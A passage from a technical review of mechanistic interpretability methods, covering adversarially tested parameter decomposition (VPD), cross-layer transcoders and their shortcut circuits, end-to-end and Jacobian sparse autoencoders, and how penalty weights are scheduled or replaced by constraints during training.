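A second prompt, in which the model has to close an angle bracket, lets us compare the tests with a direct intervention. Removing the relevant attention outputs in layer 1 from the original model cuts the probability of the bracket from 0.547 to 0.015, so the model needs them. When they are removed from a 158-part explanation, the probability stays near 1 if the importances serve as masks. Under attack, it falls to 0.021, close to the original model's 0.015.

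The sizes of these explanations aren't fully comparable, because the minimality weights differed. On the "princess" prompt, the weight was 1.0 for the six-part version and 0.09 for the 150-part one, which may explain some of the difference in size. On the bracket prompt, the weights were closer, at 0.1 and 0.05, but the explanations still had 14 and 158 parts. The failures under attack don't depend on this comparison.

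In a post about the paper, Bushnaq and colleagues argue that these results cast doubt on most other methods for finding circuits, which test with random or fixed replacements rather than adversarial ones. That is plausible, but the experiments apply adversarial ablations only to VPD's own subcomponents. Circuits made of whole neurons or attention heads could be more or less fragile.

### Too much and too little minimality

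Bushnaq and colleagues report, from experience with this model and several toy models, that the decomposition collapses and reconstructs poorly when the minimality weight is too high, and that too many subcomponents are active at once when it is too low. Too low a frequency weight produces fewer subcomponents, each with several unrelated roles. The paper gives no thresholds for these changes, so it doesn't show whether the collapse is sudden.

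The previous section explained SPD's splitting of a shared output matrix at a high minimality weight as a way to lower the penalty. Bushnaq and colleagues have since found that the splitting largely disappears when masks can't become negative, which changes how to read that result.

SPD's importance function had a small slope for negative inputs, so its masks could become slightly negative. VPD's function returns exactly zero for those inputs and passes back a small gradient only when that gradient would raise the importance. The split in SPD therefore came mostly from an implementation error and is poor evidence that a high weight favours a different kind of decomposition.

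### How much robustness to demand

Bushnaq and colleagues want a more robust decomposition but argue that complete robustness would be too strict. In a network with superposition, the interference from inactive circuits has random signs and mostly cancels, so an intuitively correct decomposition would call those circuits unimportant. But an adversary could keep every inactive circuit whose interference is positive on a given input and remove the other inactive circuits, so that the interference no longer cancels.

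In the earlier example, 1,000 inactive circuits each contribute $+0.01$ or $-0.01$ at random. Their total is typically about 0.3, or 0.1 when squared. An adversary that chooses masks for this one input can raise the total to about 5, or 25 when squared. A large error under adversarial masking can therefore mean either that the decomposition dropped needed parts or that the adversary combined harmless noise into a large total.

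Sharing the masks across inputs helps to distinguish interference from systematic faults. The signs of the interference change from one input to the next, so the worst mask for one input isn't the worst for the others. If the signs are independent, a mask shared across 65,536 positions can't raise the average squared error above about 0.13. A shared mask still exposes a systematic fault, such as a cancelling pair that appears on many inputs, as much as separate masks would.

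This weakens the argument as a defence of the results. The attacks that reached divergences of 25 and 40 already shared their masks across 65,536 positions, so simple interference shouldn't have produced such large errors. This suggests that the decomposition has systematic faults, but the comparison isn't conclusive, because a real network isn't a sum of independent contributions and small changes can compound from layer to layer. Bushnaq and colleagues expect that much more robustness is achievable.

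In practice, they propose considering which removals someone would really perform. A person who wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology might remove every subcomponent that matters only in biological text. The decomposition then needs to be right about that removal on other text, and the chosen set is very unlikely to align with the noise. This approach is sensible for a planned edit, but it gives no general target, and a decomposition that passes the test for one edit may fail it for the next.

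Combining explanations gives a more specific requirement. Suppose the sets $S_1$ and $S_2$ explain the network's outputs on two inputs. They can be merged into one account only if the network still gives the right output on the first input when all of $S_2$ is also present, and on the second when all of $S_1$ is also present. These unions are a small fraction of all possible masks, and a researcher could test them directly. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a better adversary might focus on such combinations.

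VPD's test can also be stricter than its definition of a mechanism, because clustering happens only after training. If a cancelling pair belongs to one component, the test should check whether the network can do without the whole pair. VPD instead varies the two halves separately, so it marks both as important even when the network doesn't need the pair. Clustering during training would avoid this, though Bushnaq and colleagues don't know whether the problem causes much trouble in practice.

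### Outside criticism and use

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, cites the failure at 320 attack steps and a more basic objection from Chris Olah and colleagues. In toy models with superposition, the weight connecting two features mixes the intended connection with interference from other features. Olah and colleagues therefore question APD's assumption that mechanisms simply add up in the weights. The objection is also relevant to VPD's $\Delta$-component. If the weights contain interference that belongs to no mechanism, the components of a decomposition that sums exactly to the weights must include that interference.

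A reader of the researchers' post worried that VPD relies on each part mattering on only a few tokens, while the circuits most worth finding may be active much of the time. Bushnaq and colleagues replied that VPD had captured a mechanism for attending to the previous token, using two subcomponents that are important on nearly every token. They conceded that it would be hard to separate several circuits in one layer if all of them were used on every token.

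Other researchers have begun to build on the method. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) keeps the four requirements but decomposes a model only for a chosen subset of data, which takes much less compute. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) reconstructs each matrix's output by scaling every subcomponent's contribution by its importance. This is the mask with $r = 0$ in VPD's notation, which tests removing the unimportant subcomponents together but not in other combinations.

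*Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project, used the released decomposition of the 67-million-parameter model to guide fine-tuning. Performance improved when the author switched to training a single subcomponent, the one whose description mentioned only German. This is some evidence that the subcomponent's label was useful, but the project did not train a new decomposition. No outside group appears to have published a replication of the attack measurements or the run without an adversary.

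## Transcoders and objectives with a third term

VPD's subcomponents are pieces of the network's own weight matrices. A transcoder instead replaces a layer with a new network, which may compute the same output in a different way. The prediction error and sparsity terms don't rule this out, so researchers have tried adding or substituting other terms.

### The per-layer and cross-layer losses

For an MLP with input $x$ and a transcoder with code $z$ and output $\mathrm{TC}(x)$, Dunefsky and colleagues minimise

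$$\|\mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1 .$$

Only the target differs from the SAE loss.

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) covers every MLP in the network at once. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained CLTs on an 18-layer language model and on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Let $x^\ell$ be the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the running sum that each layer reads from and adds to, and let $y^\ell$ be the output of that layer's MLP. The latents at layer $\ell$ read $x^\ell$ and write to that layer and all later ones:

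$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell} a^{\ell'} .$$

The loss adds up the errors and penalties of all layers:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_\ell \|\hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_\ell \sum_i \tanh\!\big(c\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}^\ell\|\,a_i^\ell\big) .$$

Here $\|W_{\text{dec},i}^\ell\|$ is the norm of the latent's concatenated decoder vectors. As in SAEs, including this norm prevents training from lowering the penalty by shrinking the latent's activations and scaling up its decoder vectors to compensate. The tanh function rises almost linearly from zero and then levels off at 1, so a strongly active latent adds about $\lambda$ to the loss regardless of its exact activation. This makes the penalty closer to L0 than to L1.

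### Accurate predictions from a different computation

*DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in the image generator FLUX.1[schnell], uses "faithfulness" to mean prediction error, as Dunefsky and colleagues do. In the six settings it compares, transcoders were as accurate as SAEs or slightly more so at the same L0. This result concerns only accuracy, and Ameisen and colleagues warn that even a CLT with zero error on its training data might have learned a different function from the model's, with the difference showing up only on other kinds of input.

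Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, studies a layer that takes the absolute value of each coordinate, using two neurons per coordinate: $|x_i| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$. A transcoder trained on random inputs learned almost exactly these neurons. Olah then replaced a share of the training inputs with copies of one point, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$. The transcoder learned an additional latent that fires on $p$ and outputs all of $p$, although the layer doesn't treat $p$ specially.

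Memorising $p$ lowers the sparsity term because it takes one active latent, while handling $p$ as the layer does takes three. If each active latent adds $\lambda$ to the loss and $p$ makes up a share $q$ of the data, memorising lowers the average sparsity term by about $2\lambda q$. This calculation isn't in Olah's note, but it fits the experiments, in which the product of the sparsity weight and the amount of repetition determined whether memorising latents formed.

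The two solutions have the same reconstruction error on $p$, but their Jacobians differ there. The Jacobian is the matrix of rates at which each output changes with each input. At $p$, the real layer's Jacobian for the first three coordinates is the identity matrix, because each output depends only on its own input. A single latent $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$ that writes to all three outputs also gives $(1, 1, 1)$ at $p$, but its Jacobian there is a matrix of ones.

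Olah therefore tried a third loss term, the sum of squared differences between the two Jacobians:

$$\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{TC}}\|_F^2 .$$

In the example above it equals 6, one for each off-diagonal entry. Full Jacobians take too much compute on a large model, so training compares the Jacobians' effects on random vectors instead. In the toy model, the new term removed the memorising latent, but some other latents then pointed in slightly wrong directions.

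A transcoder can also satisfy the Jacobian term in an unintended way, by using latents with large weights and very negative biases. Such a latent can contribute a large slope while being barely active, so it adds little to an L1 penalty. The tanh penalty helps because it is closer to a count of active latents. Olah also expects that matching the Jacobian perfectly would be a mistake in a real network, where superposition adds many small slopes that aren't part of any mechanism of interest.

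### Shortcuts across layers

CLTs can also use fewer latents by having an early latent write a later layer's result directly. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) reports that CLTs can turn a multi-step computation into a sum of one-step shortcuts, and that common sparsity penalties encourage this.

The researchers' longer post explains that this happens because extra decoder vectors add little to the penalty once a latent is active. If a latent writes a vector of length 1 to each of nine layers, the concatenated vector has length 3, whereas nine separate latents writing one vector each would have a total length of 9. With tanh the difference can be larger, since one strongly active latent adds about $\lambda$ however many layers it writes to, and nine add about $9\lambda$.

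Their toy network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d) from four inputs that are each $+1$ or $-1$. Four neurons in the first layer detect the ways in which the two XORs can be true:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

One neuron in the second layer adds their outputs, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU, so it is active only when both XORs are true. A CLT trained on all 16 inputs reproduced both layers perfectly without using any second-layer latents. Its eight live latents, all in the first layer, worked as a lookup table: four detected the four inputs for which the answer is true, and four detected false XORs. Per-layer transcoders trained on the same data did learn a second step that uses the first layer's results.

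Blocking the connection between the two layers shows the difference. The original network can no longer compute the answer, even though in the CLT's account the answer doesn't pass through that connection.

The experiment shows that a CLT can learn the shortcut, but not that the shortcut has the lowest loss. When the answer is true, a copy of the original neurons would have three active latents, while the lookup table has one. But averaged over all 16 inputs, the copy would have only 1.25 active latents if a bias supplied the average output, while the trained CLT had about 2. By this measure the faithful copy is sparser, so training may not have found it.

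Language models provide indirect evidence for the same conclusion. On GPT-2 small, the CLT often had over three times as many active latents in the first layer as in later ones. Per-layer transcoders trained jointly on the same data had similar numbers of active latents in every layer, so the activations don't explain the imbalance. On Gemma-2-2B, nearly all of the CLT's contribution to the top prediction came from the first two layers, while the contribution of per-layer transcoders grew steadily with depth. Different groups trained these two sets of transcoders, which may account for some of the difference.

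The two methods can also give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. Gemma-2-2B continues the MIT licence's "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". The per-layer transcoders had latents for lists of present-tense verbs, which combined with latents that favour forms of "sell". The verb-list latents fired on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 controls. Suppressing them changed the prediction to "selling", and they had the same kind of effect on an invented licence. The CLT had no such latents, and its circuit looked like pure memorisation.

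The steering results are good evidence that the verb direction matters in the model. The researchers acknowledge that these results don't show which circuit is right, because nobody knows the true one. The CLT could be correct about this prompt if the model memorises it.

The researchers' preferred fix is to penalise the sum of a latent's decoder lengths, so that writing to nine layers adds 9 instead of 3. They haven't tested it, but a reader who tried it on CLTs for the Qwen 3 models saw little change in how active latents were spread across layers. This may be because the tanh saturates. If the sum is inside the tanh, a strongly active latent still adds only about $\lambda$. Another proposal is to let each latent write only to the next few layers, which would prevent long shortcuts but not short ones.

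### How circuit tracing accounts for the error

Ameisen and colleagues replace every MLP with the CLT's prediction and call the result a replacement model. Their largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million latents, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised error of about 11.5%. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original model's on half of a set of prompts, which excluded prompts that were easy for the original model or that it got wrong.

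To study a single prompt, they add the missing part of each MLP's output back as an error node and fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their original values. The corrected model then reproduces every activation and output exactly. The error nodes resemble VPD's $\Delta$-component, and in both cases exact agreement is no longer evidence that the decomposition captures the model's computation. A CLT with no active latents would also agree exactly, because the error nodes would supply each MLP's entire output.

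Two scores measure how much of the computation passes through latents instead of error nodes. The completeness score is the share of the input to important nodes that doesn't come from error nodes. The replacement score is stricter, because it counts only influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt rather than to an error node.

| Transcoders (10 million latents) | Completeness | Replacement | Average path length |
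|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 | 2.3 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 | 3.7 |

The large gap in replacement scores may come almost entirely from path length. If a share of 0.80 survives each step in the CLT, a path of 2.3 steps keeps $0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$. For the per-layer transcoders, a share of 0.78 over 3.7 steps leaves $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$. Both results are close to the reported scores, though the estimate is rough and isn't in the paper. The CLT's steps are hardly more complete than those of the per-layer transcoders, but there are fewer of them. If some of the short paths are shortcuts, they raise the replacement score.

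Short paths can be a real simplification when several layers merely amplify the same signal. On a prompt about capital cities, the per-layer transcoders showed a seven-step chain of only Copenhagen latents, which the CLT collapsed into one layer. But Ameisen and colleagues also saw Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforcing each other from layer to layer. A CLT hides this interaction, and they note that the CLT would be unfaithful if the interaction occurs in the original model.

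A more direct test is to perturb a latent and see whether the original model responds as the corrected replacement predicts. One layer later, the predicted and actual responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Larger CLTs reconstructed activations better, but they predicted the direction of the responses slightly worse and the size much worse. Reconstruction error is therefore a poor guide to choosing a CLT if the aim is to predict the effects of interventions.

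Error nodes can also make up most of an explanation. When a user scrambled the spelling of a malware request to Claude 3.5 Haiku, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace what caused the model to refuse.

### Training on the model's output

Another approach changes the reconstruction target. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, compared three objectives for SAEs. The local one is the usual squared error plus an L1 penalty. The end-to-end one inserts the SAE's output into the model, runs the remaining layers, and compares the final predictions:

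$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \phi \|f\|_1 .$$

Here $y$ and $\hat{y}$ are the next-token probabilities without and with the SAE, $f$ is the code, and $\phi$ is a rescaled sparsity weight. The third objective adds the squared error at every later layer, with $a^{(k)}$ for the original activations and $\hat{a}^{(k)}$ for those after the SAE is inserted at layer $l$ of $L$:

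$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e+ds}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} + \frac{\beta}{L-l}\sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1}\|\hat{a}^{(k)} - a^{(k)}\|_2^2 .$$

The table shows three SAEs on a middle layer of GPT-2 small that damage its predictions by similar amounts.

| Objective | Sparsity weight | Active latents | Live latents | Rise in cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 4 | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 3 | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
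| End-to-end with later layers | 50 | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

End-to-end training needs less than half as many active latents, because it can ignore directions that have little effect on the output. A sparsity weight means little by itself, since the third objective used a weight about 17 times that of the second and still had more active latents.

Without the local term, the loss constrains the dictionary less. If later layers depend only on the sum of two coordinates, replacing $(3, 1)$ with $(4, 0)$ changes no prediction, so many different dictionaries can have the same end-to-end loss. In experiments by Braun and colleagues, activations at every layer after the end-to-end SAE were much further from the originals than with local training, and two runs with different random seeds learned quite different latents. Adding the later-layer errors to the loss brought both the distance and the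 difference between seeds close to their values under local training. In their automated scoring, the resulting latents were at least as interpretable as local ones, but training on the model's output took 2 to 3.5 times as long as local training.

The extra term has a different role from the enabling terms in earlier sections, because the KL divergence already excludes the empty code. Penalising later-layer errors favours, among solutions that all predict well, those that keep the later layers' activations close to the originals.

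Bushnaq and colleagues saw the same loss of consistency in transcoders when they matched each latent to its closest counterpart in a second run. For per-layer transcoders, the average cosine similarity fell from 0.81 with local training to 0.44 with end-to-end training. For CLTs, it fell from 0.61 to 0.35. VPD, which also trains on the output, scored about 0.5 for the directions its subcomponents read and write.

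Consistency is only weak evidence of correctness, because a shortcut that the loss rewards could appear in every run. Bushnaq and colleagues also suspect that a network may have many equally good decompositions. Leaving out the local term does not always change the hidden activations much. VPD's error on hidden activations was 0.41 under random masks, compared with 0.33 when the researchers trained on that error directly.

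### VPD's lead and what it depends on

The VPD paper's main comparison replaces all four MLP layers of the language model at once and measures the rise in cross-entropy. At the same sparsity, VPD raised cross-entropy less than per-layer transcoders or CLTs did. This held whether sparsity was measured by active parts per matrix, active parts per MLP or active parameters. However, Bushnaq and colleagues trained VPD on the model's output and the transcoders on each layer's output, so the test favoured VPD's objective.

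They then trained transcoders on the KL divergence too, with each transcoder reading either the original model's activations or activations that already contain the errors of earlier transcoders. The table gives the rise in cross-entropy for per-layer transcoders, tested both ways.

| Training | Tested on original activations | Tested on altered activations |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders, original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 |
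| Transcoders, altered activations | 1.6–2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

VPD has no lead over the transcoders when they are run as they were in training. They do far worse when run the other way, because they overfitted to the way they were trained. Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) showed the same pattern.

Suppose two layers should each add 1 to some quantity, but the first transcoder adds only 0.8. If the second transcoder reads the altered activations during training, it can make up for the shortfall by adding 1.2, which makes the total correct. Given the original activations, which have no shortfall, it adds 1, for a total of 1.8. The final prediction was accurate in training, but neither transcoder computes what its layer computes.

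Transcoders trained one at a time were less fragile. Each raised cross-entropy by 0.13–0.19 when it replaced a single layer, and all four together raised it by 0.56–0.99.

Bushnaq and colleagues attribute VPD's stability partly to its masks, which expose it to many patterns of partial removal, and partly to its use of the network's own weights and nonlinearities. The experiment doesn't separate these causes. Training transcoders on a random mixture of original and altered activations would show how much of their fragility comes from training only on original activations. The comparison also doesn't test the separate advantage described in the linear-map argument, which is that summing to the original weights limits splitting.

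### Jacobian SAEs

Sparse latents at the input and output of an MLP don't guarantee sparse connections between them: each output latent may depend on every active input latent. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, add a third term that makes the connections sparse. They train one TopK SAE on the MLP's input $x$ and another on its output $y$, and minimise

$$\mathrm{MSE}(x, \hat{x}) + \mathrm{MSE}(y, \hat{y}) + \frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}|J_{ij}| .$$

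The entry $J_{ij}$ measures how much output latent $i$ changes when input latent $j$ changes slightly. Only pairs of active latents can have nonzero entries, so with $k = 32$ there are at most $32^2 = 1{,}024$ of them. This makes the term practical to compute, and training the two SAEs together takes about twice as long as training one ordinary SAE. Unlike a transcoder, the method keeps the original MLP between the two codes, so it describes the model's own computation in new coordinates.

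A small slope doesn't always mean a weak connection, because a larger change might still have an effect. But when Farnik and colleagues lowered an input latent by 1, the Jacobian correctly predicted the size of the change in the output latent for 97.7% of pairs. They also found that Jacobians were much sparser in trained models than in models with random weights, which suggests that the term detects learned structure.

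The third term depends on both of the others. An output encoder of zeros would make every $J_{ij}$ zero, but it would also lose all information about $y$. This dependence made training unstable in an early version, which ran the MLP on the input SAE's reconstruction and trained the output SAE on the result. The reconstruction was meaningless at the start of training, so the output SAE had no useful training data, and the Jacobian term passed the instability back to the input SAE. Running the MLP on its true input solved the problem.

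Rescaling is another way to lower the penalty. For the active latents, with $W_1$ and $W_2$ as the MLP's weight matrices and $D$ as the diagonal matrix of its activation function's slopes,

$$J = W_y^{\text{enc}}\, W_2\, D\, W_1\, W_x^{\text{dec}} .$$

Halving the input SAE's decoder and doubling its encoder halves $J$ without changing $\hat{x}$. Halving the output SAE's encoder and doubling its decoder has the same effect. Farnik and colleagues prevent both changes by rescaling the decoder directions of both SAEs to length one after every step.

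The Jacobian could still shrink without becoming sparser, and this would also lower the paper's main measure, the number of entries above 0.01. The paper therefore compares several norms of the Jacobian. For example, three entries of 1, 0.5 and 0.5 have a sum of 2 and a maximum of 1. Halving them all gives a sum of 1 and a maximum of 0.5, while removing the two smaller ones gives the same sum but leaves the maximum at 1. Norms that depend mainly on the largest entries can therefore distinguish shrinking from sparsity. On Pythia-70m, the Jacobian became slightly smaller, but most of the change was an increase in sparsity.

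Farnik and colleagues varied $\lambda$ and found that small values left both SAEs close to ordinary ones. The best compromise was at about 0.5 on Pythia-410m and 1 on Pythia-70m, where the Jacobian was much sparser and the SAEs were only slightly less accurate. On Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m, every quality measure got worse when $\lambda$ was above 1.

The damage was uneven. On Pythia-160m, changing $\lambda$ had little effect on the input SAE but a large effect on the Jacobian and the output SAE, including how many of the output SAE's latents were dead or rarely fired. The researchers leave explaining this difference to future work.

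The formula for $J$ suggests a possible explanation for the output SAE's extra error. $J$ depends on the input SAE's decoder directions and the output SAE's encoder. The decoder directions have fixed length, so the penalty can only rotate them, but it can also shrink the encoder. Shrinking the encoder by 10% lowers every entry of $J$ by 10% and makes the output latents respond too weakly, much as an L1 penalty does. The norm comparison shows that shrinkage can't be the main effect on the Jacobian, but shrinkage could still explain part of the extra error. Refitting only the scale of the output latents after training would show how much of the error it explains.

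## Schedules, hard constraints and adaptive weights

The early Jacobian SAE was unstable because its third loss term took effect while the reconstruction was still meaningless. Ordinary SAEs and parameter decomposition have a milder version of this problem. A fixed weight applies the sparsity term at full strength from the first step, when reconstruction error is still too high for sparsity to be meaningful. By the time reconstruction improves, some latents or subcomponents may be permanently inactive.

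The remedies change the balance between the terms during training. *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a paper on fooling image models, divides these remedies into schedules, which follow a preset plan, and feedback methods, which adjust the weight based on measurements of the model.

### The precedent in variational autoencoders

Researchers met the same problem in variational autoencoders (VAEs) before anyone trained SAEs on language models. A VAE's encoder turns each input $x$ into a probability distribution $q(z \mid x)$ over codes, and its decoder reconstructs the input from a random sample $z$. A common version minimises

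$$\text{reconstruction error} + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(z)\big),$$

where the prior $\pi$ is the same for every input. The KL term is zero if the encoder ignores its input and always returns $\pi$. The code then contains no information about $x$, like the all-zero code of an SAE. This is called latent collapse or posterior collapse, and it often affects only some of the latent variables.

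One countermeasure is to anneal the KL weight $\beta$ by hand, starting it low so that the decoder learns to use the code, then raising it. A cyclical version raises and lowers it repeatedly. Rezende and Viola (2018), in *Taming VAEs*, object that the best settings vary greatly between models and datasets, so every new case needs a computationally intensive sweep. In a small simulation, they also found that the reconstructions of neighbouring clusters merged at critical values of $\beta$, where the slope of the error changed suddenly.

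The combined loss doesn't show whether a schedule has worked. *Learning Hierarchical Priors in VAEs* (2019) notes that a model can reach a local minimum with a good value of the standard objective and still have uninformative codes.

### Warming up the sparsity weight

Sparsity warm-up is the same idea applied to a sparsity penalty. *Occam's Gates* (2015), an early example, penalises the sum of a network's gate activations and warns that closing every gate is a local optimum if the penalty is applied too soon. It therefore raises the penalty's weight to its final value either linearly or quadratically with training time.

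The SAE gradient formula derived earlier shows what a warm-up can achieve. If the reconstruction error has length 1 and a latent's direction has the typical projection of 0.04 onto it, the latent grows only while $\lambda$ is below 0.08. If $\lambda$ is 0.4 from the start, most random latents shrink immediately. A linear ramp to 0.4 stays below 0.08 for the first 20% of the warm-up and a quadratic one for the first 45%, which gives the latents time to find useful directions. (These numbers are an illustration.)

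A researcher who uses a warm-up has to choose its length and shape, and the objective keeps changing until the warm-up ends. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso limited theirs to 100 million tokens so that the penalty would stay constant for most of training. In their hysteresis experiment, only the runs that started with too high an L0 found the right features, which supports starting with a dense code.

### Warming up faithfulness

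VPD first trains an enabling term, the size of the remainder $\Delta$, alone for 400 steps before introducing the other terms. During these steps, Bushnaq and colleagues adjust only the subcomponents, using a learning rate of $10^{-3}$, 20 times the initial rate of the main run.

The likely benefit comes from how VPD tests reconstruction. Random subcomponents don't add up to the original matrix, so $\Delta$ initially contains most of it. The masks scale $\Delta$ by factors between 0 and 1, which damages the output whatever the causal importances are. The reconstruction error is then a poor guide to which subcomponents matter. Once $\Delta$ is small, the error from masking a subcomponent is a better guide to whether it matters.

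The warm-up takes only 400 steps, before a main run of 400,000. It makes the rank-one pieces add up to the right sum, but any set of pieces with that sum satisfies it, so it does not make the individual pieces meaningful.

### Annealing the exponent

VPD also changes the shape of its minimality penalty during training. The exponent $p$ falls linearly from 2.0 to 0.4. The single-subcomponent example from the section on parameter decomposition shows why this can help. With a general exponent, its loss is

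$$\frac{s^2(1-g)^2}{3} + \beta g^p ,$$

and the slope of the loss with respect to the importance $g$ is

$$-\frac{2s^2(1-g)}{3} + \beta p\, g^{p-1} .$$

Near $g = 0$, the first part is about $-2s^2/3$, which pushes $g$ up. For $p$ above 1, the second part is zero at $g = 0$, so $g$ increases from zero for any subcomponent that affects the output. For $p$ below 1, the second part grows without limit as $g$ approaches zero. This makes $g = 0$ a local minimum for every positive $\beta$, however strongly the subcomponent affects the output.

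The table shows the best importance at $\beta = 0.1$ for two subcomponents, one with a strong effect on the output and one with a weak effect.

| $p$ | Best $g$, strong effect ($s = 1$) | Best $g$, weak effect ($s = 0.1$) | Can the strong one get stuck at 0? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.03 | No |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0 | No |
| 0.4 | 0.94 | 0 | Yes |

At $p = 2$, both importances are wrong. The strong subcomponent's importance is well below 1, and the weak one's never reaches zero. At $p = 0.4$, the best values are close to right, but training may not reach them. The strong subcomponent has a loss of 0.099 at its best importance and 0.333 at zero. If its importance $g$ starts at zero, the loss rises to about 0.343 before falling once $g$ passes 0.009. Starting at $p = 2$ brings $g$ to 0.77 before $p$ is lowered and this barrier appears.

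VPD's exponent falls to 1 at step 250,000 of 400,000, so by this formula a needed subcomponent can recover from zero before that step. Afterwards recovery is harder but not always impossible, because the training code adds a small constant to $g$ before taking the power, which makes the slope at zero finite.

Annealing $p$ also increases the sparsity pressure in VPD, because the loss weights stay fixed and importances lie between 0 and 1. An importance of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the sum at $p = 2$ and 0.40 at $p = 0.4$. Bushnaq and colleagues say the number of active subcomponents therefore starts high and falls throughout training. Early in a run, the minimality loss predicts the final count better than the current count does. A run that stops halfway has only reached $p = 1.2$, so it differs from a full run in its objective as well as its training time.

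*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright et al., 2024) introduced p-annealing for SAEs, which holds $p$ at 1 for a while and then lowers it to 0.2. In initial experiments, training had gotten stuck in local optima when $p$ was low.

Lowering $p$ increases the penalty on SAE activations between 0 and 1 and reduces it on activations above 1. For example, activations of 0.25 and 0.04 give an unweighted penalty of 0.29 at $p = 1$ and 0.70 at $p = 0.5$, while activations of 9 and 4 give 13 and 5. Karvonen and colleagues therefore rescale the weight whenever $p$ changes, using activations from recent batches to keep the total penalty roughly constant. With a constant weight, the penalty was far too weak at the start, and the results were worse than with a constant $p$.

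SAEs trained with p-annealing did consistently better than those with a constant L1 penalty in tests on models trained on chess and Othello games. Researchers know many of the features an SAE should find in these models, such as a knight on a particular square. The p-annealed SAEs matched gated SAEs at covering the known features, although gated SAEs sometimes preserved the model's predictions better.

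Annealing doesn't prevent dead latents. In *Aligned Training* (2026), the share of live latents in SAEs trained on Pythia-160M with p-annealing alone levelled off at about 73%. Combining p-annealing with the paper's own training method brought that share close to 100%.

### Turning the enabling term into a constraint

A schedule makes it likelier that reconstruction improves first, but it sets no level that reconstruction must reach. A constraint states the level directly:

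$$\text{minimise } S \quad \text{subject to} \quad R \le \varepsilon ,$$

where $S$ is the sparsity cost, $R$ the reconstruction error and $\varepsilon$ the largest acceptable error. The usual way to solve this with gradients is to form the Lagrangian

$$S + \mu\,(R - \varepsilon), \qquad \mu \ge 0,$$

and to update the multiplier $\mu$ during training:

$$\mu \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \mu + \eta\,(R - \varepsilon)\big).$$

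The multiplier is a weight on reconstruction that rises while the error is too high and falls once the error is low enough, with step size $\eta$. Platt and Barr proposed this kind of update for neural networks in 1987.

The single latent with an L1 penalty gives a small example. Let its strength be $x = 1$, so that $S = a$ and $R = \tfrac12(1-a)^2$, and let $\varepsilon = 0.125$. For a given $\mu$, the best activation is $\max(0, 1 - 1/\mu)$, which is soft thresholding with $\lambda = 1/\mu$. Starting from $\mu = 0$ with $\eta = 4$:

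| Step | $\mu$ | $a$ | $R$ | $R - \varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0.097 |
| 2 | 1.89 | 0.471 | 0.140 | 0.015 |
| 3 | 1.95 | 0.487 | 0.132 | 0.007 |
| 4 | 1.98 | 0.494 | 0.128 | 0.003 |

The values approach $\mu = 2$ and $a = 0.5$, where the error is exactly 0.125. The update reaches the weight $\lambda = 0.5$ without a sweep. In real training, the model takes only about one gradient step between updates, so $\mu$ has to change slowly.

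In the first row, $\mu = 0$, so the loss contains only the sparsity term and the best code is empty. This latent recovers because the example picks the best activation at every step, but a ReLU latent in a real SAE might stay dead. GECO, Rezende and Viola's algorithm for VAEs, minimises the KL term subject to a limit on reconstruction error, and it starts $\mu$ at 1. It also multiplies $\mu$ by an exponential of the violation, which keeps $\mu$ positive, and averages the violation over recent batches to reduce noise. In a typical run, training first reached the required accuracy and only then compressed the code.

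### Why a tolerance is easier to choose than a weight

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that a badly chosen penalty weight makes the optimizer solve the wrong problem, while a badly chosen step size for the multiplier only makes it solve the right problem poorly. A weight has no meaning by itself because it depends on the units of every term, whereas a tolerance has the units of the quantity it limits. For an SAE, the tolerance $\varepsilon$ could be the maximum share of variance left unexplained. The empty code leaves 100% unexplained, so any limit below 100% rules it out.

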